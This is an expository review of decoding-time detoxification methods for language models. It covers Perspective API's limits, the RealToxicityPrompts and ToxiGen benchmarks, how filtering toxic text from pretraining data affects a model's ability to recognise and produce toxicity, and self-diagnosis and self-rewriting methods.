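# Detoxification methods that rely on a language model's knowledge of toxic language

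## Toxic text, how it is measured, and where a method can get its knowledge of it

Detoxification methods make a language model less likely to write toxic text, which includes insults, threats, hate speech and other abuse. Language models learn to write such text from their training data, most of which comes from the web. Developers can remove toxic text from the data before training, train the finished model further, or leave the model unchanged and alter its choice of words while it writes. Methods of this last kind need a source of knowledge about toxic language to distinguish hostile words from harmless ones at every step. Several get this knowledge from the model's own pretraining, so removing toxic text from the training data may also remove the knowledge they depend on.

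### How a base model chooses the next word

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any instruction tuning or safety training. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. The last step of the calculation yields one raw score per token, the token's logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary. For a token v with logit z(v):

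P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), summed over every token w

Decoding means choosing a token from these probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses the example prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose only three tokens could follow: "her" with a logit of 2, "his" with 1 and "the" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "her" changes these to 21%, 58% and 21%. Lowering one token's logit raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. Most detoxification during decoding acts at this step, before softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

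Programs usually draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, because always taking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive text. They usually exclude the least likely tokens first. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a common setting in detoxification experiments, samples only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities total at least 90%. Another setting, temperature, divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while 0.1 gives most of the probability to the top token.

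Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in real text, and some of that text is abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic classifier over the training corpus of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It rated 4.3% of the documents toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities as sources. That share is small, but a model that writes many passages will eventually draw on it. In sets of 100 short passages that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the most toxic passage scored 0.65 on average, on a scale where 0.5 counts as toxic. Harmless prompts also led to toxic text, and some of those that led to the most toxic text simply ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

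Gehman and colleagues found at least one toxic continuation for 44% of harmless prompts from a model that they describe as trained on just Wikipedia. By their own account of the set-up, the model was CTRL, which was also trained on general web text, run with a control token that asks for the style of Wikipedia. The result shows that asking for encyclopaedic prose does not keep toxicity out, but it leaves open what a model without toxic training text would do.

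### What counts as toxic

Nearly all of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free web service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Publishers used the service to moderate comments. It counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make others leave the conversation. Perspective takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually count 0.5 or more as toxic.

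Researchers disagree about what a Perspective API score means. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) interpret it as a calibrated probability, so a text scored 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.5, but not more severely toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real collection of text. If the score is a probability calibrated on such a set, a text scored 0.5 is equally typical of toxic and harmless comments. In a corpus where one text in 25 is toxic, that text would have about a one in 25 chance of being toxic.

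Perspective also scores a text without information on who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Hartmann and colleagues list the resulting errors. The classifier flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, labels replies that argue against hate as hateful, and misses hate that relies on background knowledge. An early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. One Hindi term of abuse scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Text from language models causes further problems because Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments from online discussions. Welbl and colleagues add that the usual 20-token samples often give too little context for a judgement, and that cutting a sample off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like a swearword.

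Later papers repeat a correlation of 0.65 between the toxicity scores and human judgment, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The figure comes from a footnote in RealToxicityPrompts, for which three of the researchers judged 100 passages written by GPT-2. The correlation was 0.83 when the same three people judged 100 documents from the web. These samples are small, but one would expect a classifier trained on human text to do worse on machine text. Welbl and colleagues used a larger pool of annotators and found that people often disagreed with the high scores that remained after strong detoxification, so the scores are least reliable where the methods seem to work best.

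Jigsaw has retrained its Perspective API classifier without giving the versions numbers, and its scores have changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) rescored old material with a newer version, which changed the ranking of the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. In the RealToxicityPrompts collection, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to harmless and 232 went from harmless to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Scores from 2021 and 2026 are therefore not comparable, even for the same sentence.

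Jigsaw will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, and will offer no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to produce new Perspective scores. Papers from 2026 still use it, including Saglam and Kalogerias's *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*; *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, which compares seven models; and Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar's *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a small replication of DExperts. Saglam and Kalogerias at least reran every older method under the current version and checked their main comparison with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Their method kept its lead over its closest rival on all four models, though on two of them by less than 0.01.

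None of the possible successors to Perspective settles how to measure toxicity. Detoxify learned from Jigsaw's public datasets, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and according to its documentation it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, and that kind of change caused the trouble with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models with public weights, take a written policy as input, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with a fixed version. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so that old results still have a point of reference.

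### The standard tests

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 sentence beginnings. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale so that there would be enough toxic ones to study, and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on harmless prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones, and its toxicity probability was 48% on harmless prompts and 88% on toxic ones.

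Both figures describe the worst case, so both grow with the number of continuations sampled per prompt. Surana and colleagues sampled one continuation per prompt from the same small GPT-2, and 4.2% of those from harmless prompts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. If each of 25 independent continuations had that chance of being toxic, 66% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation. The measured 48% is lower, probably because toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts, although the classifier had also changed. The 4.2% and 48% describe much the same behaviour, so a method that looks nearly perfect with one continuation per prompt may look ordinary with 25.

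Some experiments use only the hardest prompts, a set of 1,225 for which each of the five unmodified models in the original study wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large on 1,199 of these under two procedures. It wrote at least one toxic continuation for 64% of the prompts when it generated three per prompt at temperature 0.1, and for 99% when it generated 25 at temperature 1. Under the second procedure, Qwen3-4B, a base model from 2025, did so for 64% of the prompts, so the problem is not limited to the models of 2019.

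*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tests for the kind of toxicity that word lists miss. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, and 98.2% have no slur or swearword. GPT-3 wrote the statements by continuing from example sentences of the kind wanted. For 14,174 of them, a search procedure also steered GPT-3 towards wording that a toxicity classifier would get wrong. Detectors flagged some of the benign sentences, including "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong". Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked as hate speech.

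Researchers use ToxiGen to test detectors, and some also use its prompts to try to elicit toxic text from a model. Surana and colleagues do this in their replication and score the output with Perspective. Hartvigsen and colleagues show that Perspective misses some statements like those in ToxiGen, so a low Perspective score on these prompts can mean either that the model wrote nothing hateful or that Perspective missed hateful text.

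### What detoxification costs

A model that answered every prompt with the same polite sentence would score perfectly on all of these tests. Researchers therefore also measure how a method affects the rest of the model's writing. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log P(the actual next token) over the tokens of an ordinary text, so it is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. The standard model of Welbl and colleagues had a loss of 2.40 on web text held back from training. This is a perplexity of about 11, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

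Detoxification papers use loss and perplexity in two ways. They measure loss on ordinary human text to check whether the model has become worse at predicting language. Average loss can hide differences between groups, and Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification worsened predictions more on texts by and about marginalised groups. Papers also estimate fluency by using a larger model to compute the perplexity of the detoxified model's output. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to evaluate GPT-2 Large this way and reported a perplexity of 25.45 before any intervention.

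Perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. Saglam and Kalogerias measured text from Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each with a larger model of its own family, and got 3.54 for Llama and 4.28 for Qwen. When they used one large Qwen model for both, the order reversed, with 4.46 for Llama and 4.09 for Qwen. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, so Liu and colleagues count distinct words and phrases as well.

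### Where the knowledge can come from

One option is to ask the model. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) proposed two methods that do this, both relying on a short description of the unwanted language and on what the model learned in pretraining. Self-diagnosis gives the model a text, asks whether it contains, for example, a threat, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Self-debiasing runs the prompt a second time, preceded by a line that introduces toxic text, and lowers the probability of the tokens that this line makes more likely.

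A method can also work on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Inference-time intervention trains simple classifiers, called probes, on activations from labelled examples, then shifts the activations during generation in the direction the probes identify. People supply the labels, but a probe can only find a distinction that the activations already contain.

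GeDi and DExperts keep their knowledge of toxic language in separate models from the one they detoxify. GeDi uses a class-conditional model, which predicts text differently depending on whether a toxic or non-toxic label comes before it. It compares the two predictions to work out how much each candidate token would push the text towards toxicity. DExperts adds the logits of a model fine-tuned on harmless comments to those of the base model, and subtracts the logits of an anti-expert, a model fine-tuned on toxic comments. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods that learned from Perspective's scores, but Liu and colleagues trained both of its added models on comments labelled by human annotators. The knowledge in DExperts is not entirely external, because the anti-expert began as a copy of GPT-2, which had already been pretrained on web text.

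Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which a strong model gives much more probability than a weak one does. It uses no labels or description of toxicity, so what it suppresses depends on how the two models happen to differ.

Researchers developed all of these methods on base models whose pretraining text included abuse. Before training a filtered base model, developers remove the text that a classifier rates toxic. If the classifier is Perspective, this removes most slurs but may leave politely worded stereotypes. The question is what each method can still do when its base model was trained on little or no toxic text.

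## What pretraining teaches a model about toxic language, and what filtering takes away

Ordinary pretraining teaches a language model to recognise toxic text, produce it, and represent it internally in a form that steering can use. Detoxification methods differ in which of these abilities they need, and filtering the training text weakens some of them more than others.

### Recognising, producing and representing toxic text

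Recognition means telling a toxic text from a harmless one. Researchers can test it by prompting the model, fine-tuning it on labelled texts, or training a probe on its activations. Prompting tests what the base model can already do, while fine-tuning tests how well it can learn the task. Production means giving toxic words a high probability, either spontaneously or when the context invites them. Representation means that the model's activations differ consistently between toxic and harmless text. For steering, this difference must also affect what the model writes, and a probe can find a difference that has no such effect.

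Self-diagnosis requires a model to recognize toxic text when prompted. Self-debiasing requires it to be able to produce toxic text, because the line that introduces such text has to raise the probability of the words that the method then lowers. A model could answer every question about insults correctly and still be useless for self-debiasing if that line did not make insults more likely. Inference-time intervention requires a representation that responds to steering, and contrastive decoding requires two models that differ in how readily they produce toxic text. GeDi and DExperts require the least of the base model because they rely on added models. GeDi's added model has to distinguish toxic from harmless text, and the anti-expert in DExperts has to produce toxic text.

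Next-token prediction teaches a model both to produce toxic language and to recognize it. Suppose someone posts an insult on a forum and the next person replies "please keep this civil". Training on the insult makes the model more likely to write it. Training on the reply teaches the model to predict a rebuke after an insult, which takes some grasp of what an insult is.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of learning. Its method keeps toxic words in the model's input but drops them from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. A variant penalises the model for predicting them. The researchers started from a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its training corpus for toxicity, and trained copies on a final 4 billion tokens. About 5% of these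 tokens came from Reddit posts that had failed the developers' filter.

The copy trained on these posts in the usual way became the most toxic. The original model, which was not trained on them, was the least toxic, but a probe trained on its activations was also the worst at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. Both versions of the new method gave better probes than ordinary training did, without the rise in toxic output. Another copy was trained on only the harmless sentences from Reddit, and its probes did not improve, so the gain came from the toxic text and not from Reddit's style. The experiment shows that a model can get better at representing toxic language without writing more of it, but it covers a short part of one small model's training and scored only one continuation per prompt, which is a lenient test of toxicity.

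### How much toxic text a corpus contains

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) split a corpus of 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They found that 4.14% of the samples, or about 14 billion tokens, scored above 0.5, and 73.6% scored below 0.2. The first figure is close to the 4.3% of documents that Gehman and colleagues found in GPT-2's training text. Fiction had the highest share of samples above 0.5, with 18% in BookCorpus2, a collection of unpublished books, and 11% in a set of stories from the web, compared with less than 1% in Wikipedia, GitHub and collections of scientific papers.

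Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed a much larger share of their data with the same service and threshold. Filtering out documents that scored above 0.5 removed 24% of C4, a public collection of English web pages from 2019, and 19% of the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte mixture of 22 sources.

Length probably explains part of the gap, because the documents they classed as highly toxic were 2.5 times the average length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile. If the percentages are shares of text rather than documents, 4% of documents at 3.5 times the average length would hold 14% of the text, still less than 19%. The rest may come from how each team scored long documents. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that averaging the scores of a document's parts gives an inaccurate score for the whole. A figure such as 4% therefore depends on the unit of text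 as well as the classifier.

### What filters remove and what they leave

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods they describe into eight types. Three of these target harmful text directly, by website, by word or with a classifier. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, describe no filter for harmful content, and many others give only a sentence or two. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much toxic text went into pretraining most commercial models.

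A URL filter removes every page hosted on a list of banned websites. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), this may remove a good deal of pornography but does not directly address other offensive text. Abuse on an ordinary forum stays in the data, as do news reports that quote it and dictionaries that define slurs, because those sites are not on the list.

A word-list filter drops every page that contains a listed word. Filtering with the best-known list, which Google used for the original version of C4, ignores context, so it removes pages that define a slur, quote one in a report or discuss why it offends. Arnett and colleagues found that in a set of historical newspapers, one listed insult always meant a female dog or another animal. A word-list filter also keeps hostile text written in polite words, and it would keep nearly all of the toxic statements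 in the ToxiGen dataset.

A classifier scores the text as a whole, so it can keep a long, neutral article that quotes one abusive message but may delete a short post that quotes the same message to object to it. Classifiers also do badly on text unlike their training data. When Arnett and colleagues tested a web-text classifier on old books and newspapers, it gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army".

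The effect of filtering also depends on the size of the unit of text being filtered. Prabhumoye and colleagues removed whole documents that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, which cut a small model's toxicity probability by 4.6%. Replacing toxic 2,000-token samples with harmless ones cut it by 16%. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filter individual tokens instead.

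Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which C4 also comes. Two were word lists, C4's (mostly sexual vocabulary) and HateBase (slurs). The other two were classifiers, one from Dolma (the corpus behind OLMo) and HateBERT (retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse). Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, only the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping skin from a wart, which a student wanted to keep for its health information.

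The 88.5% is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, which is a different question from whether it is toxic. The two students agreed 85% of the time.

The audit also concludes that the filters flag marginalised groups too often, but its figures point mostly to C4's word list, one of the four filters. The list accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people. For the Dolma classifier, the shares were 21% and 23%. These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they show which filter is responsible, not how often mentioning a group leads to removal.

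In their survey, Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often filters remove sentences that name a person. C4's list removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. A classifier of the same type as Dolma's removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively, and Perspective removed about 0.1% of each. Removing harmless sentences about a group probably also makes toxic language harder for a model to recognize, because the model needs such sentences to learn that naming the group is not an insult.

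Filters also miss some toxic text. Of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters, MD-Judge, a model that checks text for unsafe content, placed 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. Some of these are probably false alarms, since the students would also have kept 91.3% of the sentences flagged by MD-Judge and two similar models.

### What filtering did to 1.5-billion-parameter models

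Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by pretraining 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the training text at a time. To vary toxicity, they removed documents with Perspective toxicity scores above a threshold, testing five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried C4's word-list filter and an inverse filter that removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

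To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from Social Bias Frames, ToxiGen and DynaHate, three datasets of offensive or hateful statements, and tested it on other examples from the same datasets. The score is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. To test production, they sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, using the models without fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on a broad collection of question-answering datasets.

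The table gives the results for C4. Recognition and question answering appear as changes from the unfiltered model. The two middle columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Recognition | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4 | 88% | 50% | +1.7 |
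| Nothing | 100% | 0 | 85% | 42% | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 84% | 42% | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | 81% | 40% | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | 71% | 35% | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | 65% | 30% | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | 55% | 20% | −2.7 |
| Any listed word | 79% | −1.8 | 75% | 32% | not given |

Filtering reduced the model's toxic output much more than its ability to recognize toxicity. At a threshold of 0.5, which keeps 76% of the data, the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 42% to 30%, while recognition fell by 1.8% and question answering by 2.0 points. Longpre and colleagues note that the drop in question answering may simply reflect the smaller amount of training text. The pattern was weaker on the Pile, where the same threshold cut recognition by 1.6% and the share of harmless prompts with a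 toxic continuation fell from 44% to 35%.

The loss in recognition varied between tests. With the strictest filter on C4, the score on the hardest DynaHate test, which contains statements written to fool classifiers, dropped from 84.2 to 75.6, while the ToxiGen score dropped only from 91.1 to 90.2. ToxiGen may have been less affected because it consists largely of politely worded hostility, which toxicity filters tend to leave in the corpus.

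The inverse filter, which removes the least toxic 8% of C4, gave the best toxicity recognition of all the toxicity filters. Longpre and colleagues recommend it to anyone who wants a model for detecting toxicity. The higher proportion of toxic text may not fully explain the gain, because the filter only raises the share of text with a toxicity score above 0.5 from 24% to 26%. Question answering also improved, which suggests that the removed pages were poor training material in general. A separate quality filter, which kept the 46% of C4 that most resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books, raised recognition by 1.8%, slightly more than the inverse filter did. It also increased toxic generation by about 10%.

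Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. They also report two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, which scored 91.2 on Social Bias Frames in one set and 93.1 in the other. That gap is almost as large as the inverse filter's gain on the same test. The average over all the recognition tests differs by only about 0.1 between the two sets, so the averages are steadier than the single scores.

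A more serious limit is that the recognition scores measure how well a filtered model can learn to recognise toxic text, not what the base model already knew. Each model had 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on labelled examples before its test, enough for a model that started with little knowledge of abuse to learn a good deal. The scores are therefore relevant to GeDi and DExperts, which train their added models on labelled comments, but much less so to self-diagnosis. Longpre and colleagues suspect that prompted results would follow the same pattern, but they did not test this.

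Prabhumoye and colleagues tested how well models recognize toxic language without fine-tuning, by giving each model 32 labelled examples in the prompt. When they replaced the toxic samples in the training text with harmless ones, recognition improved by 2.5% on average across models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and by 11.5% in a model of 8.3 billion. But when they removed toxic documents without replacing them, recognition in a 357-million-parameter model fell by 8%.

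They attribute the good result partly to the equal amount of training text, and suggest that a model trained on few toxic sentences gives them lower probability. But filtering removed only 2.5% of the documents, which seems too little to explain an 8% loss, so chance variation between small models may account for some of it. Other prompted tests found little harm from filtering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), detection on ToxiGen stayed roughly level as the share of text from the forum 4chan rose from 0% to 25%. T5, which Google pretrained on C4 after the word-list filter, did well at self-diagnosis in tests by Schick and colleagues.

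The experiments suggest that the usual filters cut a model's tendency to produce toxic text by between a quarter and a half but leave much of its ability to recognise such text, at least when it gets some labelled examples. Wang and colleagues' probes, the main evidence on how models represent toxic text, suggest that filtering weakens that representation.

### Two ways a method can fail on a filtered base model

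A detoxification method can fail on a filtered base model because filtering has removed the signal it relies on. Self-debiasing, for example, compares the model's predictions with and without a line that introduces toxic text, and lowers the probability of words that the line makes more likely. If toxic words hardly ever appeared in the training data, the line may not make them more likely, and the method will have no effect on them. The difference between the two predictions matters more than the words' absolute probability, so a model that rarely writes toxic text could still give a clear signal.

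A method can also appear to fail because the model is already so rarely toxic that there is little toxicity left to remove. When a model was trained on C4 with the strictest filter, 20% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. If the continuations were independent, about 0.9% of single continuations would be toxic. An experiment with one continuation for each of 2,000 harmless prompts would then produce about 18 toxic outputs. A method that halved toxicity would reduce that to about nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

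When the signal is missing, the method lets through whatever toxic text the model still writes. When the model is rarely toxic, the method mostly wastes computation, and any loss of fluency comes with almost no reduction in toxicity. Toxic prompts help distinguish the two cases, because filtered models still write a good deal of toxic text after them. On these prompts, a researcher could compare the method with one that gets its knowledge from elsewhere, such as DExperts with an anti-expert fine-tuned from an unfiltered model. If the outside knowledge reduces toxicity and the base model's own does not, the signal is missing.

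All of the filtered models here still learned from text that contained a little toxic language. A threshold of 0.3 keeps everything that Perspective scores lower, including abuse that it scores too low. A filter that works on whole documents can keep an abusive paragraph inside a long, mild page. The 0% in the 4chan experiment refers only to text from 4chan, and Wang and colleagues describe their original OLMo model as trained on minimal toxic data. Even Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered C4 model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 55% of toxic prompts, although the hostile words in the prompts may account for some of that.

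## How self-diagnosis asks a model whether a text is toxic

Self-diagnosis is the most direct way to use what a base model knows about toxic language. Schick and colleagues ask the model whether a text is toxic without changing its weights or putting labelled examples in the prompt, so its answer depends only on the text, its pretraining and the wording of the question.

### The question and the formula

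The input starts with the text in quotation marks. Below it comes the question "Does the above text contain y?", with a short description of the unwanted language in place of y, and then the word "Answer:". The model does not have to write a reply. The program takes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and computes a score for text x:

p(y | x) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the text is "I'm going to hunt you down!", the description is "a threat", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 6% and "No" 2%, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. The formula leaves out the other 92%, which may go to a line break or the start of a longer sentence. Leaving it out helps with base models, which have not been trained to answer questions and may well continue the prompt with something else.

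Suppose that "I'm going to walk you home" gets 5% for "Yes" and 3% for "No", a score of 0.625. A cut-off of 0.5 would label both texts as threats, even though the model ranks them correctly. Schick and colleagues therefore chose the cut-off using 2,000 labelled texts, which corrects for a model that favours "Yes" whatever the text.

### The test on GPT-2's texts

The test covered six attributes that Perspective scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. Schick and colleagues adapted Perspective's own descriptions of these attributes, describing toxicity, for example, as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". For each attribute, they collected 20,000 passages that GPT-2 had generated for RealToxicityPrompts, taking the 10,000 with the highest Perspective scores for that attribute and the 10,000 with the lowest. They also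 used Perspective's scores to determine which answers were correct.

The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, classified 72.7% of the texts correctly on average, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with Perspective's. The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, reached 87.3% accuracy and a correlation of 0.74. T5 was judging text written by GPT-2, so the term "self-diagnosis" fits its task only loosely.

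For toxicity alone, the correlation between GPT-2 XL and Perspective was 0.64. Schick and colleagues compare this to the 0.65 between Perspective and human judges, but the two figures were measured on different texts. The self-diagnosis test set leaves out the middle of Perspective's scale, where texts are hardest to judge, and this tends to raise both accuracy and correlation.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher models, used a similar procedure on a harder test and got more modest results. The test used CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled by people, and the prompt included up to 20 labelled examples. Larger models again did better, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 76% of the time, well below classifiers trained for the task.

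### How much the wording matters

Schick and colleagues also varied the prompt. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" made little difference, and removing the quotation marks around the text lowered accuracy slightly. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model perform much worse. Those words are unrelated to toxicity, so some self-diagnosis errors must occur because the model doesn't treat the prompt as a question.

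The descriptions matter more for judging what the model knows. When the prompt asked only about "toxic language", without explaining the term, the smaller models performed at chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well. Schick and colleagues conclude that the small models had not learned enough about toxicity in pretraining. Compared with Perspective's wording, the description "offensive, abusive or hateful language" improved the smaller models' results, made no real difference for GPT-2 XL and worsened the results of both T5 models. Perspective's wording had an advantage because Perspective also supplied the labels.

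Newer models depend less on the definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine instruction-tuned models on five toxicity datasets, each with its own definition. Adding the dataset's definition to the prompt raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Across all the prompts they tried, including ones with examples, extra information corrected 34.8% of the errors that models made without it, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% reported confidence.

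When Casanova and colleagues gave models narrow definitions of toxicity that require an attack on a group, the models labelled too few texts as toxic, and with broad definitions they labelled too many. They also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to do better on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. A model's own concept of toxicity therefore seems to matter more than the definition it is given, though the correlation cannot prove this.

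### What T5 can show about filtering

T5 did best at self-diagnosis even though Google had filtered its training text more heavily than OpenAI filtered GPT-2's. Google pretrained T5 on C4 after removing pages that contained any of 403 banned words and phrases, among them "sex", "nudity" and "tied up". OpenAI had only excluded some offensive Reddit communities. T5's result might suggest that filtering doesn't harm self-diagnosis, or even helps it.

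The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the models differ in other ways. The largest T5 has more than seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and accuracy rose with size in both families. T5 also learned to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides, while GPT-2 learned to predict each word from the ones before it. The word list could have lowered T5's accuracy by many points, and this test would not have shown it.

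The result shows that a large model can still recognise toxic text after its training data has been filtered with a word list. It also gives some evidence that T5 can recognise profanity and sexual language, which the list targets most directly. If T5 had scored 50% on both, its average would have been at most 83.3%, even with perfect scores on the other four attributes, but it reached 87.3%. This knowledge came from pretraining, because Schick and colleagues used a version of T5 that Google had not fine-tuned on other tasks.

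T5 was probably still trained on a lot of toxic text, because filtering with a word list misses hostility expressed in ordinary words. It is therefore a poor substitute for a model trained on text filtered by a toxicity classifier.

Schick and colleagues suspect that training on biased text makes a model better at self-diagnosis. They suggest this is why self-debiasing worked better on RoBERTa, which was trained partly on web pages, than on BERT, which was trained only on Wikipedia and books. But they did not test self-diagnosis in either model, and RoBERTa also had more bias to remove. A clean test would be to put the same questions to two base models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered.

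### Models that judge and rewrite their own output

Self-diagnosis works only on finished text. Generating many passages and discarding those that the model flags wastes computation, and it fails if almost every passage is toxic. Schick and colleagues therefore built self-debiasing, which acts on each word as the model writes. More recent methods still ask the model whether its text is toxic and use the answer to decide when it should rewrite.

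Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, call their version Self-Reflective Detoxification. The model first writes freely and marks the expressions in its own output that it considers toxic. The most frequent ones form a list, usually of 50 words. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top five were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". "Not" appeared on the lists of two other models, because those models had flagged phrases such as "are not capable of being civilized".

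The model then continues a set of prompts while a program checks each new word against the list. When a word matches, the model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text is toxic, much as in self-diagnosis. If it answers "Yes", it rewrites the text and continues from the new version. The program saves each original with its rewrite, and the researchers fine-tune the model to prefer the rewrites. The fine-tuned model needs no checks while it generates text.

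Fine-tuning on ToxiGen prompts reduced the share of outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, measured on 4,000 held-out ToxiGen prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller Llama model, ToxiGen training reduced its toxic outputs from 33.7% to 8.0% on ToxiGen, but only from 9.2% to 7.3% on prompts from another dataset, ParaDetox.

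A model that can make a text less toxic may not be able to judge reliably which of two texts is less toxic. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked Mistral-7B to make its answers less toxic over several rounds, then showed it two of its own answers and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than it had succeeded in reducing toxicity. The test is hard, since the answers initially had an average toxicity score of only 0.05 and many pairs must have been nearly equal. Feedback from a second, stronger model lowered that average to 0.022, compared with 0.043 without that feedback.

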